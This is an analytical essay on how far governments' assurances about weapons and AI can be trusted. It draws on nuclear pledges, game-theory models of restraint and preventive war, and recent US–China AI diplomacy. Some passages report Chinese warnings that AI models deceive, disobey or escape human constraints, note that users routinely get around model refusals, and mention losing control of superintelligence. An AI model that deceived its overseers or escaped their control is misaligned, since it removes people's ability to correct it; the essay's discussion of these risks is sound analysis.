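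In 2013 China published a defence policy paper that did not mention its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. By the reasoning in the earlier Bayesian example, leaving out a routine assurance should be much stronger evidence than giving it. Some Western analysts were worried, but it turned out to be a false alarm. A Chinese general explained that the paper had a different format from earlier ones, and later papers restored the pledge. An omission is more informative when a government still doesn't give the assurance after people have asked about it.

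China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "under any circumstances". But a Chinese military textbook from 2004 lists situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats, including conventional attacks on its nuclear facilities or major cities. The same text upholds the pledge, and one Western analyst thinks the list is a bluff meant to deter such attacks. Kristensen and colleagues add that Chinese officials have privately claimed a right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

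In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that China is applying to the United States the policy it once applied to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s China built enough weapons to strike back at Soviet cities and then stopped, although its weapons could still barely reach the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and feared that American missile defences and precise weapons could leave China unable to retaliate. They decided on the size of the new force in 2015 and 2016.

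The halt in China's nuclear buildup in the 1980s is evidence of restraint, since an expansive government would have been less likely to stop. The current growth is harder to judge, because restrained and expansive governments would both be building now. Their behavior should differ later, once the force can clearly survive an attack. American forecasts have also been unreliable. In 1984 US military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's published estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

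China has promised to keep its nuclear arsenal at the "minimum level" but has never said what that level is, so the promise is weak evidence of how it would use the weapons. Its no-first-use pledge is more specific. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has departed from it, and Cheng agrees but thinks the leadership might abandon it if the regime's survival were at stake. Both judgements seem sound. There is fairly good evidence that China does not plan to start a nuclear war, but little evidence of what it would do if it were losing a conventional one.

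China has offered to put its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first into a treaty. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Shen suggested that the nuclear powers could negotiate a binding agreement if the United States doubts China's word. This would make breaking the pledge slightly more damaging politically. But the United States relies on the option of first use to protect its allies, so China can make the offer with little risk that Washington will accept it.

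### Kept and broken pledges

| Statement | What rivals believed | What was true | When it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gives up germ weapons, 1969 | Soviet weapons scientists thought it was a trick | True, apart from a little toxin kept by the CIA | Toxin exposed in 1975; Soviet disbelief lasted into the 1980s |
| Soviet Union joins the germ weapons ban, 1972 | Western suspicion, with little proof | False: the programme was expanding | Defector in 1989, official admission in 1992 |
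| India calls its nuclear test peaceful, 1974 | Pakistan and Canada disbelieved it | The device was a bomb, but usable weapons came much later | 1997 and 1998 |
| Iraq denies having banned weapons, 2002–03 | The US government was sure it was lying | Largely true | 2004 |
| Italy accepts the ban on using gas, 1928 | Ethiopia had no means of deterring a breach | Broken from December 1935 | Within months; Italy admitted it in 1996 |
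| Britain, France and Germany promise not to use gas, 1939 | Each prepared for a breach | Kept in battle, though Britain planned for first use | German nerve agents discovered in 1945 |
| Soviet Union pledges no first use of nuclear weapons, 1982 | Most Western governments called it propaganda | Never tested; forces had practised striking first | Partly, from 1992 |
| China pledges no first use of nuclear weapons, 1964 onwards | American officials doubt it in a crisis | Never tested; most warheads still in storage | Not yet known |

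The gas cases give the clearest comparison because governments made the same promise but did not all keep it. They kept it only when the other side could retaliate. Germany kept the promise and Italy broke it, but Germany was no more trustworthy. Fear of retaliation is much less effective at enforcing promises not to build a weapon, since nobody can retaliate against a programme they haven't found. The Soviet Union built its germ weapons even though it faced thousands of American nuclear warheads.

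Promises not to build weapons depend more on inspection. The Soviet breach went unproven for nearly two decades under a treaty that had no inspectors. Iraq gave up most of its banned weapons under a mixture of inspections, sanctions and bombing, but its case also shows that inspections can work without convincing a government that has made up its mind. A weapon's military value matters too, but governments judge it differently. American leaders, unlike Soviet leaders, thought they could do without biological weapons. The value also depends on the enemy's defences. Mustard gas was of limited use against European armies with masks but very effective against Ethiopians without them.

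None of these explanations shows that the nuclear pledges themselves made a difference. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, not even those that have always reserved the right to strike first. A forecaster should therefore have expected decades of Chinese restraint with or without China's no-first-use pledge.

The table also can't show how often governments keep their word about weapons. It has only eight cases, all of which had to become public to be included. Such cases tend to come to light when a regime collapses or loses a war, as in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Iraq, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Famous cases can therefore make governments look less honest than they are. Wars can similarly make alliances look less reliable than they are, because they tend to test the least reliable ones. Even the score for these eight cases is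 disputable, since a reader could reasonably count India's statement or the Soviet pledge either way.

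## Whether overwhelming power would change a government's aims

Fear of retaliation kept Germany from using gas against the Allies in the Second World War, but Italy used it in Ethiopia, where it had little to fear. A government with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would have nobody to fear, so what it says today may be a poor guide to what it would do then. It may already want to dominate others and be waiting until it can, or it may come to want this only once domination is easy. Evidence about the present government's sincerity helps in assessing the first possibility but is little help with the second.

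### Why a rising power's promise fails

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) used models to show that a promise of future restraint can fail even when both states know each other's strength and wishes, so neither can bluff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide the yearly income from a territory. A war would permanently give the winner all of the income but destroy a fifth of it. Each state has an even chance of winning today, but the rising state's chance will soon be 80%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining four fifths, or 40% of the original income. If it waits, the rising state will demand at least what it could expect from fighting then, which is 80% of four fifths, or 64%. That would leave the declining state at most 36%, so it will fight now if it is patient.

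Both states would have done better to split everything evenly for ever, but the rising state has the same commitment problem as Russia before 1914. For a patient state, war follows if

rise in the rival's chance of winning × share of the value that survives a war > share that a war destroys

Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 70%, the left side would be 0.16 and the declining state would wait. The speed of the shift matters too, because a slow shift gives the declining state many more years of its present share.

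The formula assumes that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. Under that assumption, the condition cannot hold if a war would destroy more than half the value, which seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers. But a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage could fight with little damage to itself, so its rival might expect to keep almost nothing by waiting.

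Better information about intentions would not solve this problem, and Powell thinks it sometimes makes war more likely. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders grew more certain of what he wanted and less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

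Monteiro, however, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts caused by military investment. They think such investment explains most large and rapid shifts. They argue that if rivals could see the investment perfectly, they would attack to stop it, and a government that foresaw this would not invest, so preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the investment is happening. This argument fits AI awkwardly because companies build much of it for profit, so development may go ahead even when it alarms foreign governments, and because outsiders can photograph a data centre without learning what the models inside can do.

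### A game of restraint and preventive war

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Two difficulties recur in their answer.

The *power shift problem* is that today's evidence and penalties may count for little later. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The *type shift problem* is that the government's wishes may change. Rosato's doubts about future intentions apply even more strongly here, because no official has ever held this kind of power and so none has a record of using it well. A rival may suspect that the government's wishes will become more aggressive as it gets closer to dominance.

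Their model has four steps:

1. The leading government is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival knows only the odds.
2. It chooses whether to send a signal of restraint, and how costly a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
4. If there is no war, the leading government gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

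Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 10 units in a war, an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its dominance, and its rival would lose 100 from that exploitation. The signal is a pledge that carries a penalty if the government breaks it, which ties its hands.

| Outcome after the pledge | Restrained government | Aggressive government | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
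| No war, and the government holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No war, and it exploits its dominance (penalty 20) | −20 | 80 | −100 |
| No war, and it exploits its dominance (penalty 120) | −120 | −20 | −100 |

The pledge can't show the rival whether a government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose only restrained governments made it. The rival would then attack any government that didn't make the pledge and leave the others alone. An aggressive government that stayed silent would lose 10 in the war. If it made the pledge, it would avoid the war and could then hold back and get 0. It would therefore make the pledge too, which contradicts the assumption that only restrained governments do. Raising the penalty for breaking the pledge doesn't help, because a government can avoid any penalty by keeping its word.

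If the penalty is 20, the aggressive government does not intend to keep its word. It pretends to be restrained, waits, and then gets 100 − 20 = 80.

Spending money in advance fails for a different reason, which is that an aggressive government gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid a war that costs 10. An aggressive one would pay up to 110, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to win 100. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. The same is true of costs that a government will pay later whatever it does.

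### When tying hands works

The pledge works if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 120, an aggressive government would lose 20 by exploiting its advantage, so it holds back. Both types of government make the pledge and keep it. The rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A forecaster could then predict restraint with some confidence while being as unsure as before about what the government wants.

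Patell and Guest found one exception in which the pledge does separate the types. An aggressive government might fear leaving its advantage unused, for instance because its rival could catch up. Suppose it values leaving the advantage unused at −15, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 120. If it makes the pledge, it will lose at least 15 whatever it does later, but if it refuses, it will lose only 10 in the war that follows. So it refuses, and the rival learns that it is aggressive by going to war with it. This requires the penalty to be at least the gain from dominance plus the loss from war, which is 110 in this example.

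Audience costs are already weak for assurances, and they look far too small to restrain a government with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest allow that even a dominant country would still lose something, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been admired for its prosperity.

That remaining penalty may matter more than they suggest, because the gain of 100 is the hardest number to defend. It should measure only what domination adds to what the country would have had anyway. If AI made the United States or China vastly richer without coercing anyone, the extra benefit of dominating a rival might be small, at least for leaders who mainly want wealth and safety. If it were worth 15, a penalty of 20 would be enough to deter them. Leaders who want obedience for its own sake, or who think they can't be safe while a hostile government survives, would value it much more highly.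 We can't learn from the model which kind of leader will be in office.

### How sure the rival has to be

In the example, the rival loses 10 by fighting and 100 if the other government tramples it. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 10%, so it must be at least 90% sure of restraint. In the earlier Bayesian example, an assurance raised the forecast of limited aims from 60% to 61%, and accepting inspections raised it to 88%, both below the 90% the rival would need.

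The standard is harder to meet if a government's aims might change. Even a rival that is completely certain the government is currently peaceful would choose war if it saw a 15% chance that the government would turn aggressive before gaining its advantage, and no signal about present intentions could change that choice.

Doubts about the technology have the opposite effect. If the rival sees only a one-in-five chance that dominance is possible at all, it needs to be only 50% sure of restraint, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. A rival that was already 60% sure would hold back without hearing any assurance. The rival's expected loss from war matters as much. If a preventive war would mean a loss of 80 for the rival, because the leading country has nuclear weapons, being 20% sure of restraint is enough even when dominance is certain to be possible.

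For these reasons Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible in practice than in their starting model. Rivals may also expect an advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise has to last only until they catch up.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper defines such disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. American economic growth could cause the second outcome without any hostile act, so even a fully credible American promise not to attack or coerce China would not remove that fear.

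### Removing the option to dominate

A government that cannot prove it would resist the temptation to trample others could try to remove that temptation by making trampling impossible, or nearly so. Patell and Guest call such a measure a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, a country might build AI systems that lack the abilities domination would require, such as designing radically new weapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask.

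It would be very hard to build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that reliably refuse to use them. Dangerous abilities tend to come with general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users regularly find ways around refusals, and anyone who holds a model's underlying files can cheaply train the refusals away. An AI system that never worked directly with weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its limits on to the next. They point out that this would also make mistakes harder to correct, and that someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

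A more modest proposal is to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. But training does not always make a system follow its specification, and a government could rewrite the document or keep a different version for its armed forces. I therefore think the text itself is little better evidence of a government's intentions than a speech.

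It would be more valuable if removing the principle required a public procedure and outside audits, as Patell and Guest suggest, because rivals could then watch for its removal.

Guarding against changes of personnel means increasing the number of people whose agreement a leader needs. Patell and Guest examine US war powers law, under which presidents have often used force first and told Congress within 48 hours. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", but it defined this as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not qualify, since it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert operations are an even bigger gap, because a president can limit notice of them to eight members of Congress.

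Their most direct answer to the problem of small penalties is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. In principle the deposit could be as large as the gain from dominance. There are three problems with it:

- **When to return it.** If the holder gives the deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could keep indefinitely in a country it does not control and use remotely. That country could seize or destroy them after a breach.
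- **How much to deposit.** A sum that Congress would accept today might mean nothing to a country that AI had enriched, and a sum that would still matter then is probably unacceptable now. One tentative idea is to deposit historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful.
- **Theft.** A country strong enough to trample its rivals might take the deposit back by force, although it would have to overpower the holder and the victim at the same moment.

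They also describe weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would shut down a country's own military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a weapon that fires only when it detects an attack is useful to an aggressor who can fake one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today, and are not sure it should.

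### Is such dominance possible?

All of this matters less if no country can get a decisive advantage. In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why they doubt that AI will soon overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down nearly everything the rival launched.

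Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and the defender can add decoys that play recordings of a submarine. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If an AI system had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten would be only 60%, and nobody could rehearse the attack without risking a war. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed.

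Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal and would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence.

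The opposing case depends on how fast AI advances. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Countermeasures take time, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that countries renew their nuclear forces slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, an attacker might find a weakness long before the defender could replace the equipment. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy adds that rivals might be unable to detect a breakthrough in how a country analyses intelligence it already collects, so they would have no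 reason to start on countermeasures.

The sceptics have the better argument if AI improves at a pace other governments can match. But AI has been advancing quickly enough that a forecaster should not assume they will keep up, and a probability like the one in five used above is easier to defend than zero.

Governments might also be unable to hold on to dominance. Rendall and colleagues warn that countries racing towards superintelligence could lose control of it. A government's promises about how it would use the technology would then be irrelevant, even if they were sincere.

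They also note that unfounded fears of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. A commentary published by LawAI argues that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race won't "rule the world", and that if AI undermines deterrence, it endangers international security no matter who wins.

### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

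A country that gains power does not always expand its aims quickly, as America's long detachment from European alliances showed. Winter-Levy also points out that overwhelming technological superiority did not let the United States impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban, which suggests dominance may be worth less than the country that has it expects.

The closest precedent for a decisive lead is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not attack the Soviet Union or use the bomb again. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes President Harry Truman as determined to avoid using it again. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which a civilian commission held. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon"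 and that it killed women, children and unarmed people, according to the commission chairman's diary, and he turned the request down.

His government did not announce this reluctance. NSC-30, a secret policy paper of September 1948, warned that giving Moscow the slightest reason to doubt that the United States would use the bomb might provoke Soviet aggression. A Soviet analyst who took the lack of an assurance as a bad sign would have misjudged Truman. But the analyst would have been partly right to worry, because Truman told military leaders that same month that he would use the bomb if necessary.

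The monopoly was also much weaker than the advantage people fear from AI. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that American planners expected Soviet forces to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. In 1949 a military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. An aggressive government with the same arsenal might well have held back too. Suppose that 95% of restrained governments and 70% of aggressive ones would have done so. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.4, which would raise a forecast of restraint from 60% to only 67%.

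Some influential Americans did want to use the advantage before it disappeared. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the idea. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards the air force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for advocating preventive war in an interview. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace".

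Gentile cautions that Truman's memoirs make the policy of those years sound more like deterrence than it was, since the military was planning to win a war. The restraint depended heavily on the president, and NSC-30 left the decision to use the bomb to him alone. Even a Soviet forecaster who knew Truman's intentions in September 1948 would have had to guess who would make that decision after the November election, which most American commentators expected Truman to lose.

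## What the United States and China say about AI and what they do

Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI like the one Truman had on the atomic bomb, so nobody can yet observe how either would use one. A forecaster can still ask what each government has promised and to whom, what it would lose by breaking its word, and whether its conduct matches its promises.

### China's warnings about loss of control

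When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, but she was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials have talked about "controllability" for years, and the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. China's 2023 rules, for instance, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which a model could do while still deceiving its developers.

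Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pointed out in the same forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and grew more interested as those models approached the frontier. A government would behave this way if it was honestly worried, because the danger had come closer, or if it wanted to lead the world on AI and needed to sound responsible. Lu did not say which motive explained the change.

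Documents for Chinese officials and engineers are a better guide to the government's views than a speech to an international conference. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI was tending to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. In November an essay in *Qiushi* warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

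Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who took loss of control seriously would be 60% likely to let *Qiushi* print such an essay in a given year. Leaders who did not might still be 20% likely to allow it, because the essay also supports China's diplomacy on AI. The likelihood ratio would be 3, so the essay would raise a 50% forecast that they take the risk seriously to 75%. But it is almost no evidence of whether China would use AI to dominate other countries, since leaders who planned to do that would also want AI they could control.

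The same distinction helps in reading *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a list that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) updated in October 2026. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, so it has an interest in whether Beijing would negotiate. In one entry, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a blatant danger that people ignore. Another entry is China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which about thirty countries agreed that AI should be safe. Four entries record the views of Chinese scholars rather than the state. Nearly all 13 entries are statements, and one of the few acts is the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute in February 2025. Because MIRI was collecting promising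 signals, the list can't show how many discouraging ones there were.

Even so, Chinese officials have made the same offer to many audiences over several years, and refusing talks would embarrass them if another country accepted. The list is therefore decent evidence that Beijing would negotiate, but weaker evidence that it would accept limits that hurt its interests.

Like its offer of a no-first-use treaty, China's proposals for global AI rules are weak evidence of its intentions because Washington is unlikely to accept them. In October 2023 China's foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another of DigiChina's contributors, sees the new body as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and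 to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Founding an organisation takes money and effort, but a government would spend both to gain influence as readily as to make AI safer.

Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Schaefer explains that such models become riskier to release as they grow more powerful, but also give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from releasing a strong model because it was dangerous, it would give up some of that influence, and outsiders would learn more from this than from another speech. Arcesati mentions reports that restrictions may be coming, though Beijing's motive might be to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

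### Surveillance, weapons and industrial policy in China

China's worries about AI have not led it to slow down. MIRI cites the government's 2017 AI plan as an early sign of willingness to cooperate on governance. In the same plan, the government set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It has been competing for that position for nine years, though Chinese officials seldom talk about winning a race.

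China is also trying to do without American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best Washington lets them buy, because China wanted to build its own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. Turning down good chips slows Chinese AI now in return for independence later. A government would accept that delay if it feared being cut off or if it was preparing for a confrontation.

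Surveillance in Xinjiang is the clearest evidence of how Chinese leaders use AI on people who cannot resist. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police there used to send data to a system for identifying suspicious people. The grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and not socialising with neighbours. The authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region, and in 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that this might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government describes its policy as counter-terrorism and vocational training.

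None of this contradicts Xi's call for human control, because officials were in control throughout. Anyone forecasting how the Communist Party would treat people who could no longer retaliate should give Xinjiang more weight than speeches about mutual benefit, although a government that fears separatism at home may have no wish to police foreigners. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations, but Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

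China has supported limits on military AI in principle but defined them so narrowly that they would restrict very little. In 2018 its diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started, which hardly any army would want. The following year the government wrote in its defence policy paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In February 2026, at a summit in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but China and the United States did not.

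### The American aim of winning

American leaders describe their aim more bluntly. In July 2025 Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", in a speech quoted in the forum essay *Please don't win the AI race*. In its AI plan that month, the White House called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump still refused to slow AI development in September 2026. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported at the start of October that he had rejected cooperation with Beijing, a week after agreeing to a dialogue with it. Three weeks later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two prominent American visitors that the countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

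Some of the American language about AI began as lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Companies that want subsidies and light regulation have good reason to say this whether or not it is true. A president who repeats it may be revealing much more about which domestic allies he wants to please than about what he would do to China.

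The administration's conduct matches its words, at least on limits to AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority will receive reports or punish anyone. Trump would have had little reason to sign it if he were quietly planning enforceable rules. A forecaster should take him at his word here, as with his speech to the United Nations.

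What the administration would do with the lead it wants is less clear, but the best current evidence is how it uses its existing one. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

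Beijing uses its own advantages in the same way. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By May 2026 the resulting shortages were serious enough for the White House to list Chinese promises about them among the achievements of a summit. Both governments already use a technological or industrial lead to put pressure on the other, though neither has been able to threaten the other's survival with one.

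### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked its own government to put an assurance about AI into a contract. The company barred the armed forces from using its models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, but Anthropic would not give up its two limits.

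In February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote publicly that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had fallen behind on surveillance. Allowing all lawful purposes would have permitted some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out, because American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

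The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon argued that the limits created unacceptable uncertainty about operations (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). Anthropic sued in March. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the label "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

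A month later, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label and that one judge dissented.

The Pentagon refused to be bound by limits that it said it had no wish to cross. This is fairly weak evidence that it planned to cross them, because most armed forces would dislike giving a supplier a veto over their operations, whatever their plans. Suppose that 95% of defence departments planning mass surveillance would refuse Anthropic's terms, and that 60% of those with no such plan would also refuse. If the probability that the Pentagon had such a plan was 20% before the refusal, it would rise to only 28% afterwards.

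The supply-chain label is harder to explain innocently, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. It suggests that officials wanted to discourage other companies from setting their own limits. The episode is strong evidence that this administration won't let private companies restrict military AI, whatever it plans to use the AI for.

Foreigners have less to gain than Americans from either side's position in the dispute, because neither side promised not to use AI against people abroad. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected people in the United States, and Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

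As far as outsiders know, no Chinese company has had a comparable dispute with the People's Liberation Army. This is weak evidence of the army's restraint, because China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that objected in public would probably lose in court.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

The Trump administration says it has since agreed with China on something close to Anthropic's limit on weapons. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not, and a general could satisfy the second by approving a thousand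 strikes with one keystroke. As Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The administration might agree to this with Xi after refusing it to Anthropic because a supplier can enforce a contract by withdrawing its product or going to court, while Xi cannot check whether an American officer took part in a decision.

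China's account does not include the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he does not mention weapons. The two governments' accounts of most of their talks since 2024 have differed in this way.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
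|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing about AI in the White House fact sheet; Bessent separately announced talks on keeping powerful models from non-state groups | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI, with no details of its scope |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for incidents, and agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | An "AI dialogue" and a channel for incidents, with no mention of the new name |
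| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must remain under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |

The Lima statement has the best claim to be a real agreement, because both governments published it and it concerns one identifiable decision. But it requires very little of either, since no leader is likely to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. It also does not prohibit AI from influencing that decision. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. A president with only a few minutes to respond may therefore depend on AI to detect whether an attack is happening. Sun wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

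Before the Lima statement, the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the United States sending mainly technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel collapsed when the Biden administration left office, and one of the posts that supported it was also lost. The two sides held no further formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

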